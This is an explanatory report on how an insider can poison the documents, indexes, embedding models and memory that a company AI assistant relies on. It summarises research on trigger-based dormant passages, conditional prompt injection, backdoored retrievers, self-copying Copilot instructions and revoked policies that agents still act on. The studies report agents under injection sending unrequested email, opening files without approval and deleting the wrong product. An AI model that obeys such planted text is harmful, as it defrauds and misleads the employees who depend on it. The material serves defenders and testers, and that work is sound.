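Knowing which words colleagues will type probably helps an insider get a planted document retrieved, but this is an inference, because none of these experiments compared writers who knew an organisation's language with writers who did not. The retrieval figures do show room for such an advantage. Korn's plain passages, written without any attempt to tailor them to the retriever, reached the model much less often than the crafted ones, and AuthChain's documents nearly closed that gap by mentioning everything in the question. An insider could do much the same from memory, and the page would look like any other. Zhao and colleagues likewise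 limited the false links in the knowledge-graph experiment to names and relations already in the graph, so that the links would be harder to notice.

Knowing which subjects have only one page should help an attacker, and experiments partly support this. *One Shot Dominance* and *PoisonedRAG* both found that attacks succeed less often as true documents outnumber false ones. When all five retrieved texts were planted, Zou and colleagues recorded success rates of 99% to 100%. A single false page on a subject with no true page differs slightly, because the model would also receive several irrelevant texts. The success rate would probably be high there too, but that is an extrapolation.

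**A credible author.** Invented endorsements inside a document made models more likely to follow it, as the jump from 9% to 45% shows. A trusted name in a page's edit history may not have the same effect. Many assistants may pass the model only the text of a passage, perhaps with a title and a link, so the model never sees the author's name. The name could still matter to the clerk, who may click through to the page, recognise a colleague from the finance project and stop checking. None of these experiments measured that.

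**Editing a page that people already use.** The closest measurement of this comes from the public web. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI agents that run many web searches and then write a report. They found that the same few Reddit threads and similar pages kept turning up for different questions on a topic. They then added text to one such page by intercepting the search results on their way to three open-source agents, so nothing false appeared on the live web.

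The added text recommended an invented product or service in about 13 words, attached to a search snippet of about 25 words. When a search returned the altered snippet, the agents mentioned the invention in 38% to 51% of their reports. When they received whole threads, with the added text at the end and making up at most 4% of the words, they mentioned it in 30% to 53%. They never mentioned it when the search had not returned the page. Plausibility also mattered, since an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 67% to 100% of the reports whose agents had seen it, and an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%.

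This is close to what the contractor did on the payments page. The genuine text around the exception already matches the clerk's question, so the attacker does not have to add text to get the page retrieved. But the web experiment tested recommendations for invented products, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, and a product recommendation contradicts nothing. It did not test whether a model trusts a sentence more because it is on an official page. Zhang and colleagues also object that earlier work on poisoning assumes write access, which they say is often unrealistic for private or curated stores. That objection is fair for outsiders, but employees get write access with the job.

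### When the planted text is an instruction

An instruction payload has to meet the same retrieval condition, and the model then has to follow the instruction. Zou and colleagues tested this for comparison, using five planted texts with instructions to give a particular answer. PaLM 2 gave that answer on 62% of Natural Questions, 71% of MS-MARCO questions and 93% of HotpotQA questions.

*One Shot Dominance* has more recent figures for a single document containing this kind of instruction. GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer to between 47% and 77% of questions, depending on the dataset, and DeepSeek-V3 to between 48% and 73%. GPT-4o did so for 25% to 49%, and Llama 3 70B for 18% to 22%. The newest of these models dates from March 2025. Developers have since worked to train models to resist injected instructions, so these percentages are not a reliable estimate of how often an assistant deployed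 by a company in December 2026 would comply. That rate also depends on what the assistant can do and how many different wordings the attacker gets to try.

Llama 3 70B was much better at ignoring commands in documents than at doubting claims in them. It obeyed a planted instruction on about a fifth of questions but gave AuthChain's false answer on 81% to 86%. Retrieval doesn't explain the difference, because the retriever returned the instruction documents for at least 81% of questions in every dataset.

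Being good at ignoring commands in retrieved text does not make a model good at rejecting false statements, because it still uses the text as information. The assistant's job is to find statements about company policy and answer from them, and its system prompt often includes an instruction to rely on the retrieved passages over its own memory. Even a model that never obeyed a command in a document would still tell the clerk that the case is exempt.

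The model would need a reason to reject the exception, such as a page that contradicts it, a missing approval, or the general fact that criminals exploit exceptions like this one. A cautious model might add a warning for that last reason, because standard anti-fraud advice is to phone a supplier before changing its bank details. If the false statement concerned something arbitrary, such as which internal team has to approve a refund, the model would have much less reason to reject it or add a warning.

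### From benchmarks to company search

In its limitations section, *One Shot Dominance* lists private knowledge bases with strict access controls among the settings it did not test, and none of the other experiments described here used a company's own documents. Real company search differs from the benchmarks in several ways, only some of which help the attacker. The claims below about these differences are inferences from how search works, except where a measurement is cited.

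*Permissions* affect which passages an assistant can retrieve. A benchmark has one collection for everybody, but a company assistant searches only what the person asking may open. If the contractor's new page is in a project space that the accounts team cannot read, no clerk's question will retrieve it. It is worse for the company if the full payments policy is restricted to finance managers while the planted page is open to everyone. A clerk's question would then retrieve only the false page, but a manager's would retrieve both, so a manager who checks the assistant's answer would see nothing wrong.

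*Keyword matching* is common in company search, often combined with the vector comparison described earlier. The experiments by Korn and by Lu and colleagues used vectors alone. Keyword matching favours passages that contain the same form numbers, system names and abbreviations as the question, which should give attackers who know the company's vocabulary a greater advantage over outsiders who don't. It would do little against a planted text that copies the whole question, since that text contains every keyword.

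Some search tools use *recency ranking*, which moves newer documents up the list. It would favour the contractor's page in March and count against it by September. A false exception added to an existing page may avoid this penalty, because many wikis record only when the page as a whole last changed. If a colleague corrects a phone number on that page in July, the tool ranks the exception as if it were also written in July. The endorsement experiment suggests that models also respond to dates written into the text, separately from the ranking, although the researchers did not test dates apart from endorsements.

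Duplicate files are common on shared drives. In the worked example, five copies of the true policy, all scoring above 0.83, would fill all five places and keep the planted page out. But many search tools remove near-identical results, which would reduce the five copies to one and let the planted page back in. Duplication can also help the attacker. Because indexed passages overlap, a single false sentence on a long page may appear in two passages and take two of the five places. In *PoisonedRAG*, planting two texts instead of one raised the success rate from about 50% to between 64% and 76%, though the two texts were different, not copies of one sentence.

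The benchmarks also give the attacker the exact question. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey target future questions or stored records that the attacker cannot specify in advance, but only two of the 56 defence papers address that broader kind of attack. Exact wording probably matters little for the clerk's question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, their attack still succeeded on 79% to 93% of them, and rephrasing never lowered AuthChain's success rate by more than six points on any model.

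Earlier conversation made a larger difference. After three rounds of related discussion, AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and by 17 to 20 points on the other two datasets. The researchers suggest that the earlier turns may have supplied evidence for the right answer. When an employee asks a single question about a payment, the assistant has no earlier turns to draw on.

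Reported success rates also depend on how researchers count success. Many count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply. Korn counted only replies that got the answer wrong, and by that count the crafted passage succeeded against single search on 83% of all questions, compared with about 92% under a looser count. In a company, some of the remaining replies would show the employee both the true and the false answer, as Copilot did with the plain false sales report in *ConfusedPilot*. None of these benchmarks measured whether the employee would then pick the right one.

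Because these differences have opposite effects, no simple correction turns a benchmark percentage into a forecast for a particular wiki. A company can get a better estimate by testing its own system. It could copy part of its index into a test environment, add a few harmless false statements on subjects covered by one page and on subjects covered by several, and ask the assistant about them through accounts with different permissions.

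## How planted content stays dormant

The contractor's exception was on the payments page from March to September without affecting anything, although the assistant could have retrieved it on any day. Planted content can stay dormant that long for three reasons. Nobody may have asked the question it answers. The author may have written it so that the retriever returns it only for a particular word or topic. Or the text may contain a condition that makes the model act on it only for a certain user, on a certain date or after a certain event. An insider can combine these, but they require very different amounts of skill.

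### Waiting for a question

The exception on the payments page stays dormant because clerks seldom ask whether a change of bank details is exempt from the call. The retriever may return the page many times for questions about payment dates or invoice formats, and the exception then sits in the model's context without affecting the answer. A log showing that the assistant uses a page every day is therefore little evidence that any particular sentence on it has affected an answer.

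The insider influences how long planted content stays dormant by choosing its subject. Someone would ask about a false rule on annual leave within days, and a colleague would probably spot the error. A false rule about recalling a payment from a foreign bank might go unused for a year, and few people would know the correct rule. But the longer the content stays dormant, the more likely somebody is to rewrite the page first. The experiments below can't show how often that happens, because they measure dormancy in questions or conversation turns, not months.

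### Documents that only certain questions retrieve

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on a driving agent, an agent that answers general-knowledge questions and an agent that works with health records, all of which look up stored examples or passages before they act. The researchers searched for a short string of tokens that moves any question containing it to a region of the vector space far from ordinary questions. They put the same string into their planted examples, so these lie in that region too. A question without the string falls outside the region and retrieves genuine examples.

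The attack used 20 planted examples among about 23,000 for the driving agent, four among 10,000 passages for the question-answering agent, and two among 700 for the health-records agent. When the question contained the trigger, the retriever returned only planted examples in 81% of tests on average, and the attack achieved its final effect, such as a collision, in 63%. The "> 80%" success rate in the paper's abstract matches the retrieval figure, so 63% is the better guide to harm. Without the trigger, the agents' accuracy fell by an average of only 0.74%.

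The weakness of this attack is that somebody has to type the string. The researchers added it to the questions themselves, which a contractor who has left the company cannot do. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, avoided the problem by using words that people type anyway, such as the names of brands and celebrities. They adjusted the planted passage *p* token by token to make this quantity as low as possible:

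$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{sim}(p,q_j)-\mathrm{sim}(p,q_j^{+})\Big]$$

Here *q_j* is an ordinary question, *q_j⁺* is the same question with the trigger word added, and sim is the similarity score the retriever uses to rank passages. A low value means the passage scores poorly for ordinary questions and well for questions on any topic that contain the trigger word. When the passage just repeated the trigger word, the retriever never returned it.

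Chaudhari and colleagues planted one such passage among more than eight million and tested 25 questions per trigger, three times. The retriever missed the passage for at most 11% of triggered questions. When the passage contained a command to disparage the brand or person, four small models did so for 80% to 96% of questions, compared with 0% without the attack. When the command was to refuse to answer, the models refused 67% to 100% of questions, but this result is less impressive because they already refused 7% to 57% of those questions without the attack.

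Later attacks use both approaches. PR-Attack, a 2025 method described in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), again needs a trigger in the prompt as well as planted documents. BadRAG and AIP, covered in a survey by Xu and colleagues, tie planted text to natural topics, as *Phantom* did.

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) measured how hard it is to make a document both easy to retrieve and dormant. Each attack planted a pair of documents. It succeeded if both appeared in the top five results for the target question and the retriever returned them for fewer than 30% of harmless questions. This standard is lenient because each scenario had only five harmless questions, so documents retrieved for one of them still counted as dormant. On 67,941 posts from a security question-and-answer site, 19 of 50 attacks got both documents retrieved for the target question, but only three of those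 also stayed dormant. On Wikipedia articles, all 25 attacks achieved retrieval for the target question, but none stayed dormant. Security vocabulary was so unusual in the Wikipedia collection that the retriever returned the planted documents for almost any question touching on security.

Combining keyword matching with vector search cut the 19 retrievals to zero. But in a smaller collection, 20% to 44% of attacks succeeded when Thornton optimised the documents for both kinds of matching.

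An insider can probably get narrow retrieval with much less effort. Chaudhari and colleagues needed to optimise their passage because it had to match every question containing a particular word, regardless of subject. A contractor who cares about only one supplier can write an ordinary page about that supplier, with its real name and account codes, and few questions about anything else will retrieve it.

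### Text that contains its own condition

A document can also reach the model regularly but do nothing until a condition is met. Willison (2024), in *3rd March 2024*, credits Johann Rehberger with demonstrating this on Microsoft Copilot. According to Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?*, applications increasingly give the model the user's name and email address, so an injected instruction can target one person. If it targeted only the clerk, a finance director who asked the same question from their own account would get the correct answer.

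Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest thing to a controlled test in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. They wrote 896 pairs of malicious instructions and hid them in documents that an agent read while doing a harmless task, such as summarising email. One instruction in each pair told the agent to act immediately, and the other told it to wait until the user said a certain kind of thing, which the user did in the next message. The agents worked in test versions of banking, chat, travel and office software, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent made the harmful tool call, such as sending money.

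| Model | Immediate version succeeded | Conditional version succeeded | Conditional version acted on too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| **Mean** | **2.4%** | **16.5%** | **1.9%** |

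Szczepaniak and colleagues think the conditional version works better because models and filters have learned to resist commands that demand immediate action but have rarely encountered delayed ones. In their tests, a model that Meta had trained specifically to resist injected instructions still carried out 11.8% of the conditional commands, always after the trigger. By then the command was part of the conversation's history, which the model gives more weight than newly retrieved text.

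In nine commercial products, mostly coding agents, the conditional version succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials and the immediate version in at most 3%. These figures are rough because each product had only 30 trials, and several products ran on small, cheap models.

The most successful triggers were polite remarks that end a conversation. Grok-4.20 acted on 60% of those, compared with 19% of triggers that named a task and 2% of a more abstract kind. Nearly every conversation ends politely, so these triggers were also the least selective, and they delayed the attack by one message. Szczepaniak and colleagues describe conditions based on a user, a date or an event but did not test them, so the 16.5% should not be applied to an instruction that waits six months for one particular manager.

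These conditions resemble those in logic bombs, such as Davis Lu's check on his account, but a computer evaluates a logic bomb's condition exactly. A model can apply a condition only if the relevant fact, such as today's date, is in its context. Even then, it may fail to follow the instruction or act too soon, as Llama 3.1 8B did in a tenth of cases. A logic bomb can also run by itself at midnight on the chosen date, whereas planted text takes effect only in response to a question, so a date condition sets only the earliest day it can take effect.

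An insider could also plant a false policy that takes effect months after publication, as genuine policies often do. The model would only have to apply the rule as written, without obeying any hidden command. None of these studies measured how well that works, but it seems the easier method for an insider.

### A retriever with a built-in trigger

A contractor who builds the company's search system could create a dormant fault without editing any pages, by supplying or altering the embedding model that determines which passages are close to a question. This takes more access than the payments contractor had.

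Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, trained two such models on 27,500 normal examples and about 2,750 that paired a question containing a trigger with an irrelevant passage. An agent then used each model to search an unchanged collection and answer 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

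The compromised retriever changed F1 by at most 1.92 points on questions without the trigger, and that largest change was an improvement. On questions with the trigger, F1 fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points. A company that compared average scores before and after the contractor's upgrade would have seen nothing wrong.

In another version, the retriever learned to promote one irrelevant document already in the collection. For at least 99.8% of triggered questions, that document was among the top three results in every round of searching. Without the trigger, it appeared for less than 3% of questions. An insider who also had write access could presumably get the retriever to promote a false page they had written, which would remove most of the uncertainty about whether the page would be retrieved.

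One of the triggers was a common English word. On 90 ordinary questions that contained it, F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers. An insider who picks a common word risks having ordinary questions set off the fault before it is useful and while colleagues may still be watching the new system.

Deleting pages would not repair this fault, and the wiki's edit history would not show it. Further training on clean data left triggered F1 at least 23 points below the normal level, so the safer remedy is to replace the embedding model and rebuild the index. The language model can have a similar fault. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained models that send out a user's stored details when certain ordinary topic words appear together. The company would then have to replace the language model.

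### Why testing misses dormant content

Suppose that one question in 10,000 activates a planted sentence. If every question independently has the same probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one of *n* questions activates it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one question in 10,000 activates a planted sentence, 500 random test questions have about a 4.9% chance of activating it at least once (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). If employees then ask 20,000 questions in a month, the chance is about 86%, and the expected number of activations is two. Testers would need roughly 30,000 random questions for a 95% chance of activating the sentence at least once, and somebody would have to recognise the wrong answer.

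Testing with random questions can also miss rare bad answers. If 500 random questions produce no bad answers, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate of bad answers is below about 0.6%. At 20,000 questions a month, it could still get nearly 120 bad answers.

Activation does not guarantee harm, because the model may not follow the planted sentence. If it follows the sentence in half of activations, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 2.5% in the test and 63% in the month.

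The formula assumes that questions arrive independently, but real ones often come in bursts. For example, several clerks may ask about the same supplier on the same afternoon. If activating questions always came in groups of ten and still averaged two a month, a group would arrive about once every five months. The chance of any activation in a given month would then be about 18% instead of 86%.

Test questions are not independent either. If the testers write all 500 from a list of frequently asked questions that omits changes of bank details, the chance of finding the exception is close to zero, and another 5,000 questions from the same list would barely help. Testers are also very unlikely to trigger a condition tied to a particular user if they run every test from one test account, or a condition tied to a date that has not arrived. The attacker doesn't have to rely on chance, because the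 contractor's email in September prompts the clerk's question. A few questions about risky subjects, such as exceptions to payment checks, would help the testers more than thousands of random ones.

An average score can hide planted content even when a test activates it. In one set of 1,000 TriviaQA questions that Xu, Hua and Xiao used, eight happened to contain the trigger word. A random test of 500 similar questions would almost certainly include at least one question with the trigger, but eight wrong answers in 1,000 lower the average by at most 0.8 points. Harmless differences between the original and compromised retrievers were often larger than that, so testers have to check individual answers.

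Task completion is also a poor guide to whether an attack has succeeded. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) planted harmful content in one request and triggered it in a later one. Under attack, Gemini 3 Flash completed 65% of the users' own tasks and Qwen3.5-Flash completed 66%, but the attacks succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini and 11% against Qwen.

### When nobody reads the answer

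A clerk who asks the assistant about a bank change reads the answer before any money moves, and may find it odd enough to phone the supplier anyway. If the company lets an agent process these requests, the agent can retrieve the same planted exception, skip the call and change the account details without any employee reading the exception or advice based on it. A false line in a runbook could likewise lead an agent to switch off a backup or open a network port.

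*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) identifies payments, code deployment, credential use, data export and deletion as the points where dormant content becomes dangerous. It cites results from *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which planted false memories in AI assistants. Once an assistant had retrieved such a memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of tests. The overall rates depended heavily on the model and on how it managed its memory.

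Agents have also taken actions that no user requested. In *Phantom*, the planted passage led Llama 3 8B to send an email through its email tool for 64% of triggered questions. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes a 2024 attack in which a malicious email or shared document made the assistant open other messages and files without anyone's approval.

In other cases the agent performs the requested action on the wrong target. Li and colleagues ran 1,896 cases on seven models, mostly with simulated tools. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time when the agent used the planted false information within the same request, but 41% to 69% of the time when it stored the information and used it in a later request, depending on where it was stored. In one case a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used the correct tool but with a product number supplied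 by the attacker, so it deleted a different product. With real file, database and web tools in an isolated workspace, the attacks succeeded in about 40% of 150 cases for each of two models.

Planted text can still work after a failed attempt. When Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a planted instruction to memory, the attack initially worked in 41% of cases. Li and colleagues then gave the failed cases another trigger in a new session, without planting any new text, and the total success rate rose to 86%. Agents also run their own searches while they work, so they can reach a page that no employee has asked about.

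Requiring a person to approve each action helps only if the approval screen shows the detail that the attacker changed. An employee who sees "remove discontinued product" will approve it, because that is what they asked for. They will also approve a supplier payment if the screen shows the supplier and the amount but not the account number.

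## How planted content survives its author's departure and its own deletion

The payments page remained unchanged when the IT department closed the contractor's account in March. Office software generally keeps the documents of people who leave, because their colleagues still need them. Even if the company later finds and deletes the false exception, an AI system may already have copied it into other documents or its own memory.

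### What happens to a leaver's documents

Microsoft 365 gives each employee a personal file store called OneDrive. According to Microsoft's *OneDrive retention and deletion*, deleting an employee's account starts a countdown to the deletion of their OneDrive, 30 days by default, but blocking their sign-in or removing their licence does not. The employee's manager automatically gets access to the files, and a related Microsoft help page notes that colleagues can still open anything the employee had shared. After the countdown, the OneDrive spends 93 days in a recycle bin that search does not cover before it is deleted permanently. Retention policies and legal holds override this schedule.

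Before a departing employee's OneDrive is deleted, their manager can move files elsewhere. Microsoft's *Simplified file transfer for departing employees* describes an option that moves many files at once and keeps them shared with the same people. A planted document among them would remain in the manager's chosen location after the OneDrive was deleted.

In Google Workspace, an administrator can transfer a leaver's files to a colleague, but this does not change who has access, according to Google's *Transfer Drive files to a new owner as an admin*. The previous owner can keep editing the files until an administrator deletes their account or changes their permissions. Files that nobody transfers are recoverable for 20 days after the account is deleted, according to Google's *Delete or remove a user from your organization*, while files in shared drives stay because the organisation owns them.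 In *Data transfer upon user account deletion*, a post on a Google forum, a user complains that the transfer option has disappeared from the deletion screen, although Google's help page still describes it.

A wiki page usually stays in place when its author leaves. In Confluence, Atlassian's wiki, a page's creator owns it by default. Atlassian's *Transfer ownership of your content item* suggests passing ownership to a colleague to show who is now the "point person" for the page. The new owner's name then appears under the title, according to Atlassian's *Transfer content item ownership from one user to another*. Administrators can also filter for pages whose owners are no longer active and reassign them in bulk, a feature that John, an Atlassian product manager, announced on the company's forum.

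If the accounts manager takes over the contractor's pages in this way, a clerk who clicks through from the assistant's answer will see the manager's name under the title, though the manager may never have read the page. The edit history should still attribute the exception to the contractor, but that name can disappear too. Atlassian's *What happens when an account is deactivated vs. deleted?* explains that deleting an account replaces the person's name with "Former user" throughout Confluence and leaves their pages in place. In *Former user (Deleted)*, a customer, Agius, asked how to identify such an author, and another forum member replied that the software keeps only an alphanumeric account ID. A feature request, Atlassian's *Retain and Display Deleted User Names in Confluence*, objects that this makes incidents harder to investigate. Deactivating the account instead should keep the name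 visible.

Planted content can therefore outlast the evidence about its author. If the company deleted the contractor's Microsoft account at the end of March, the default schedule would erase the contractor's personal files, including any drafts of the exception, by the start of August, before the clerk asks about the bank details in September.

### The index after a deletion

An assistant answers from its index, so it can keep using a page until the indexing software detects that the page has changed or been deleted. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured this delay in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the fake sales report from *ConfusedPilot*. The employee who planted it could create and share documents but had no control over Copilot or anyone else's prompts. Her fake had failed without added instructions, because Copilot linked to both the fake and the real report and the director could compare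 them.

Deleting the fake report removes that safeguard. After the researchers deleted it, Copilot kept answering from it for about 42 seconds and gave a broken link, so the director could not open the report or see its author. When they removed only the false text and kept the document, Copilot used the text for about 74 seconds. It could also write new documents from the removed text for about 39 seconds, but not after they had deleted the whole report. The paper's sample conversations are less reliable than these timings, since one attributes the deleted fake to the honest manager.

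New content took longer to have an effect. With one malicious document among 100 genuine ones on the same topic, Copilot's answers changed after 74 seconds. With 50 among 500, they took almost seven minutes to change.

A 42-second delay is less likely to help a contractor who left six months ago than to confuse the people cleaning up, who may test the assistant immediately and wrongly conclude that the deletion failed. But a system that refreshes its index once a night could keep using a deleted page for another day. If its indexing job adds new pages but never removes old ones, it could use the page indefinitely. To clear the indexed copy, an administrator has to delete the page's passages from the index or rebuild the index, and also clear any cached answers.

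The timings are two years old, and Copilot's indexing may have changed since. Microsoft's promise of immediate indexing for edited files describes the design, not measured performance. A company can measure the delay by deleting a harmless test document and repeating a question that only that document answers.

Depending on what people do with it, a false answer can have effects long after the delay ends. In the *ConfusedPilot* scenario, the director saves Copilot's answer in a new document, and the employee then deletes her fake document. Copilot can later retrieve the director's document and repeat the false figures to someone else. RoyChowdhury and colleagues report chaining two of their attacks but give no success rate.

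### Documents that an assistant writes

At the company with the payments page, a clerk could start such a chain by pasting the assistant's answer into the team's training notes. The exception would then be in two documents, which makes the false answer more likely, and the newer one would have a trusted author. An assistant that searches repeatedly could also find the notes and treat them as confirmation of the page. If someone deleted the page, the exception would remain in the notes.

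Planted instructions can make an AI assistant copy them into new documents automatically. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated this in Word in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), published on his blog, En Klype Salt. An employee asks Copilot to draft a report and attaches a document containing hidden instructions. Copilot follows them, changing figures in the new report and copying the instructions into it. When a colleague later gives Copilot that report as source material, it does the same again, even if the original document no longer exists.

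The hidden text can be white on a white page. Word removes colour and font size before passing a document to the model, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, so Copilot reads text the employee cannot see. The instructions spread only when someone uses an affected document in another Copilot draft or edit.

Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. Its first countermeasure, a new editing feature released in April, blocked his original wording, but a reworded version got through on the day he verified the fix. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. Måløy repeated the attack the next day on GPT-5.6, the latest model available. When he published on 28 July, without the exact wording, he knew of no robust fix for this type of attack. Microsoft told customers to treat unfamiliar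 content with caution and to review what Copilot produces.

This is the clearest available evidence about what Microsoft has changed since *ConfusedPilot*. The company has altered the editing feature and the model, but neither change stopped Copilot from following instructions in a document. En Klype Salt gives no success rate, so the finding shows only that the copying can happen in a widely used product. The attacker in Måløy's scenario is an outsider who gets a document to the victim. An insider could put the same text in a report template that colleagues already use, which would probably spread it faster.

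Copied instructions may be easier to find than copied false statements. An instruction that reproduces itself tends to keep much of its wording, and a text search finds it even if it is in white text to hide it from readers. A false statement can change a little each time someone summarises it. "Certain changes need no call" might become "calls are required for most changes" in the training notes, and a checklist might omit the call. Someone has to find and correct each of these documents separately.

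### Agent memory

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, use one equation to describe how an agent's memory changes between sessions:

$$M_{j+1}=F(M_j,\,C_j)$$

Here *M_j* is the memory before session *j*, *C_j* is everything that passes through the session, including any pages the agent reads, and *F* is the rule for updating the memory. Deleting the payments page keeps it out of future sessions but does not change the memory the agent has already built up, and every later version depends on that memory.

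Yang and colleagues tested agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. In the first phase, the agents visited a malicious web page while doing ordinary tasks. In the second, they did 20 rounds of unrelated tasks, and the researchers counted the rounds in which an agent carried out the attacker's command.

Some of the agents kept a fixed amount of recent text in memory and dropped the oldest. Ordinary injected instructions disappeared once that memory filled up. Yang and colleagues' instruction remained in every round because it made the agent revisit the malicious page, and so reread the instruction, before acting. Blocking or correcting that page should therefore break the cycle. This would not work for agents that store notes in a searchable database, where the attack left about 240 copies of the instruction that someone would have to find and delete.

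The attack succeeded in about 77% of rounds when the agent stored its history word for word. When a model first condensed the history into reflections or lessons, the rate fell to about 12% for reflections and between 3% and 15% for lessons. Yang and colleagues do not regard summarising as a defence, because a command that survives it can become a permanent rule.

Summaries would probably protect even less well against a false statement than against a strange command. A model summarizing a task is likely to drop a command to visit a web page as irrelevant, but keep "these bank changes need no call" as a useful lesson. None of these experiments tested this.

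Other agents store whole examples of past work and imitate them. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) tested a data-analysis agent that runs on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a document that resembles ordinary project notes, and the agent runs the code in it. The code builds a memory of 100 normal records and ten that recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks. It labels those ten as safe and validated.

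The researchers then asked 12 routine questions. The agent retrieved 48 records in total, 23 of which (47.9%) were planted, although planted records made up only 9% of the memory. The agent combined the results of a keyword search and a vector search, so a planted record needed to rank highly in only one of them.

The experiment measured only retrieval, so the 47.9% is not the share of tasks in which the agent did something unsafe. Srivastava and He wrote both the planted records and the questions, and the attack requires an agent that runs code it finds in documents. But the result shows that a few records can disproportionately influence what an agent reads. The planted records stay in memory until someone purges them, even if the project notes are removed.

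To clean an agent's memory thoroughly, an administrator has to delete every entry that came from the planted page or a copy of it. This is feasible if the system stored the source of each entry. If it did not, the safer choice is to restore the memory to its state before the agent first read the page, which also discards anything useful the agent has learned since.

### Records marked as withdrawn

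Some memory systems keep outdated facts for audit purposes and only mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether that mark stops an agent from using the outdated facts. They loaded five systems with an old policy that permitted something harmful and a new one that prohibited it. One old policy, for example, allowed an organisation to send personal data to outside vendors. The researchers then asked an ordinary question and let a model choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

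The study involved no attacker, so it provides no evidence about how easily an insider can plant a record. In eight scenarios the withdrawn record was a policy the organisation had once approved, and in the ninth it was a stored instruction to grant access. The study is relevant because a company that discovers the false exception may well mark it as withdrawn and assume the problem is over.

When the researchers wrote both policies into the systems directly, two configurations returned the withdrawn one. Graphiti did so by default, and mem0 only after the researchers switched off a filter that is normally on. Both ranked the withdrawn policy above its replacement in every scenario. The models saw the text of both policies but not the mark showing that one had been withdrawn, so they could not tell which was in force. They took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials.

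| Defence on the two exposed configurations | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to the model to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Check on the chosen action, with the withdrawn policies supplied | 18.1% |
| Filter that excludes withdrawn records from retrieval | 0% |

Shen and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the unsafe-action rate into two factors:

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe}]=\Pr[\text{returned}]\times\Pr[\text{unsafe}\mid\text{returned}]$$

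In these two configurations, retrieval always returned the withdrawn policy, so the first factor was 1. The 43.1% therefore reflects how the models chose between two contradictory texts. The filter reduces the first factor to 0, so the choice of model no longer matters. The other defences act only on the second factor, after the model has read the withdrawn policy.

The second factor varied greatly. Grok-4-Fast took the unsafe action in 15% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 60%, and more capable models were not consistently safer. The rate was 81% in scenarios where the system prompt contained no rule on the subject and 12.9% in those where it explicitly forbade the action. Most of the unsafe actions in the second group came from a single scenario about deleting backups. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much a rule in the prompt helps.

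Under its normal settings, mem0 withheld every record that carried an expiry mark, so the paper's abstract overstates the problem when it reports that no system enforces revocation by default. The broader problem is that the mark is often missing. When the researchers supplied the policies as plain text and left the systems to work out that one replaced the other, Zep marked the old policy in six of nine scenarios, Graphiti marked it in four, and the other three systems never did. Zep also did not expose the mark to applications, so they could not filter on it.

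Shen and colleagues built a guard for such cases. It first withholds any record that the memory system reports as withdrawn, then looks for pairs of records that make incompatible claims about the same subject and withholds the older of each pair. Where the system reported withdrawals, the guard reduced unsafe actions to zero, as the plain filter had.

Without direct marks, the guard's results varied by system. On mem0 it prevented all unsafe actions, while the filter had allowed them in 5 of 810 trials in one configuration and 24 of 810 in the other. On Zep the guard caught only four of 14 withdrawn records, and agents still took the unsafe action in 315 of 810 trials, compared with 364 without the guard. On two other systems it did slightly worse than no defence. Across all the tests without direct marks, it withheld 22 of 132 records that were still valid. An earlier version used the order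 of the search results to decide which record was older. On one system it withheld the valid policy and kept the withdrawn one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

The guard's preference for newer records could be harmful on the payments page, because the contractor's exception is newer than the genuine rule. If the two were separate records and the guard detected the conflict, it would withhold the genuine rule and pass the exception to the clerk's assistant. The guard would help only after the company had added a correction with a later date. The filter has a similar limit, because nobody marks a planted record as withdrawn until someone discovers it.

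Even when a record is correctly marked as withdrawn, the filter can miss later records based on it. In another experiment on Graphiti, an agent acted on the withdrawn policy, and the researchers saved its decision as a new record that was not marked as withdrawn. With the filter on, the next three agents took the unsafe action in 72%, 80% and 83% of runs. When the researchers instead passed the decision through Graphiti's normal process for storing information, Graphiti kept an active record in only 22 of 358 cases, and agents took the unsafe action in 8% to 13% of runs. Applications that deliberately log every decision are closer to the first version of the experiment.

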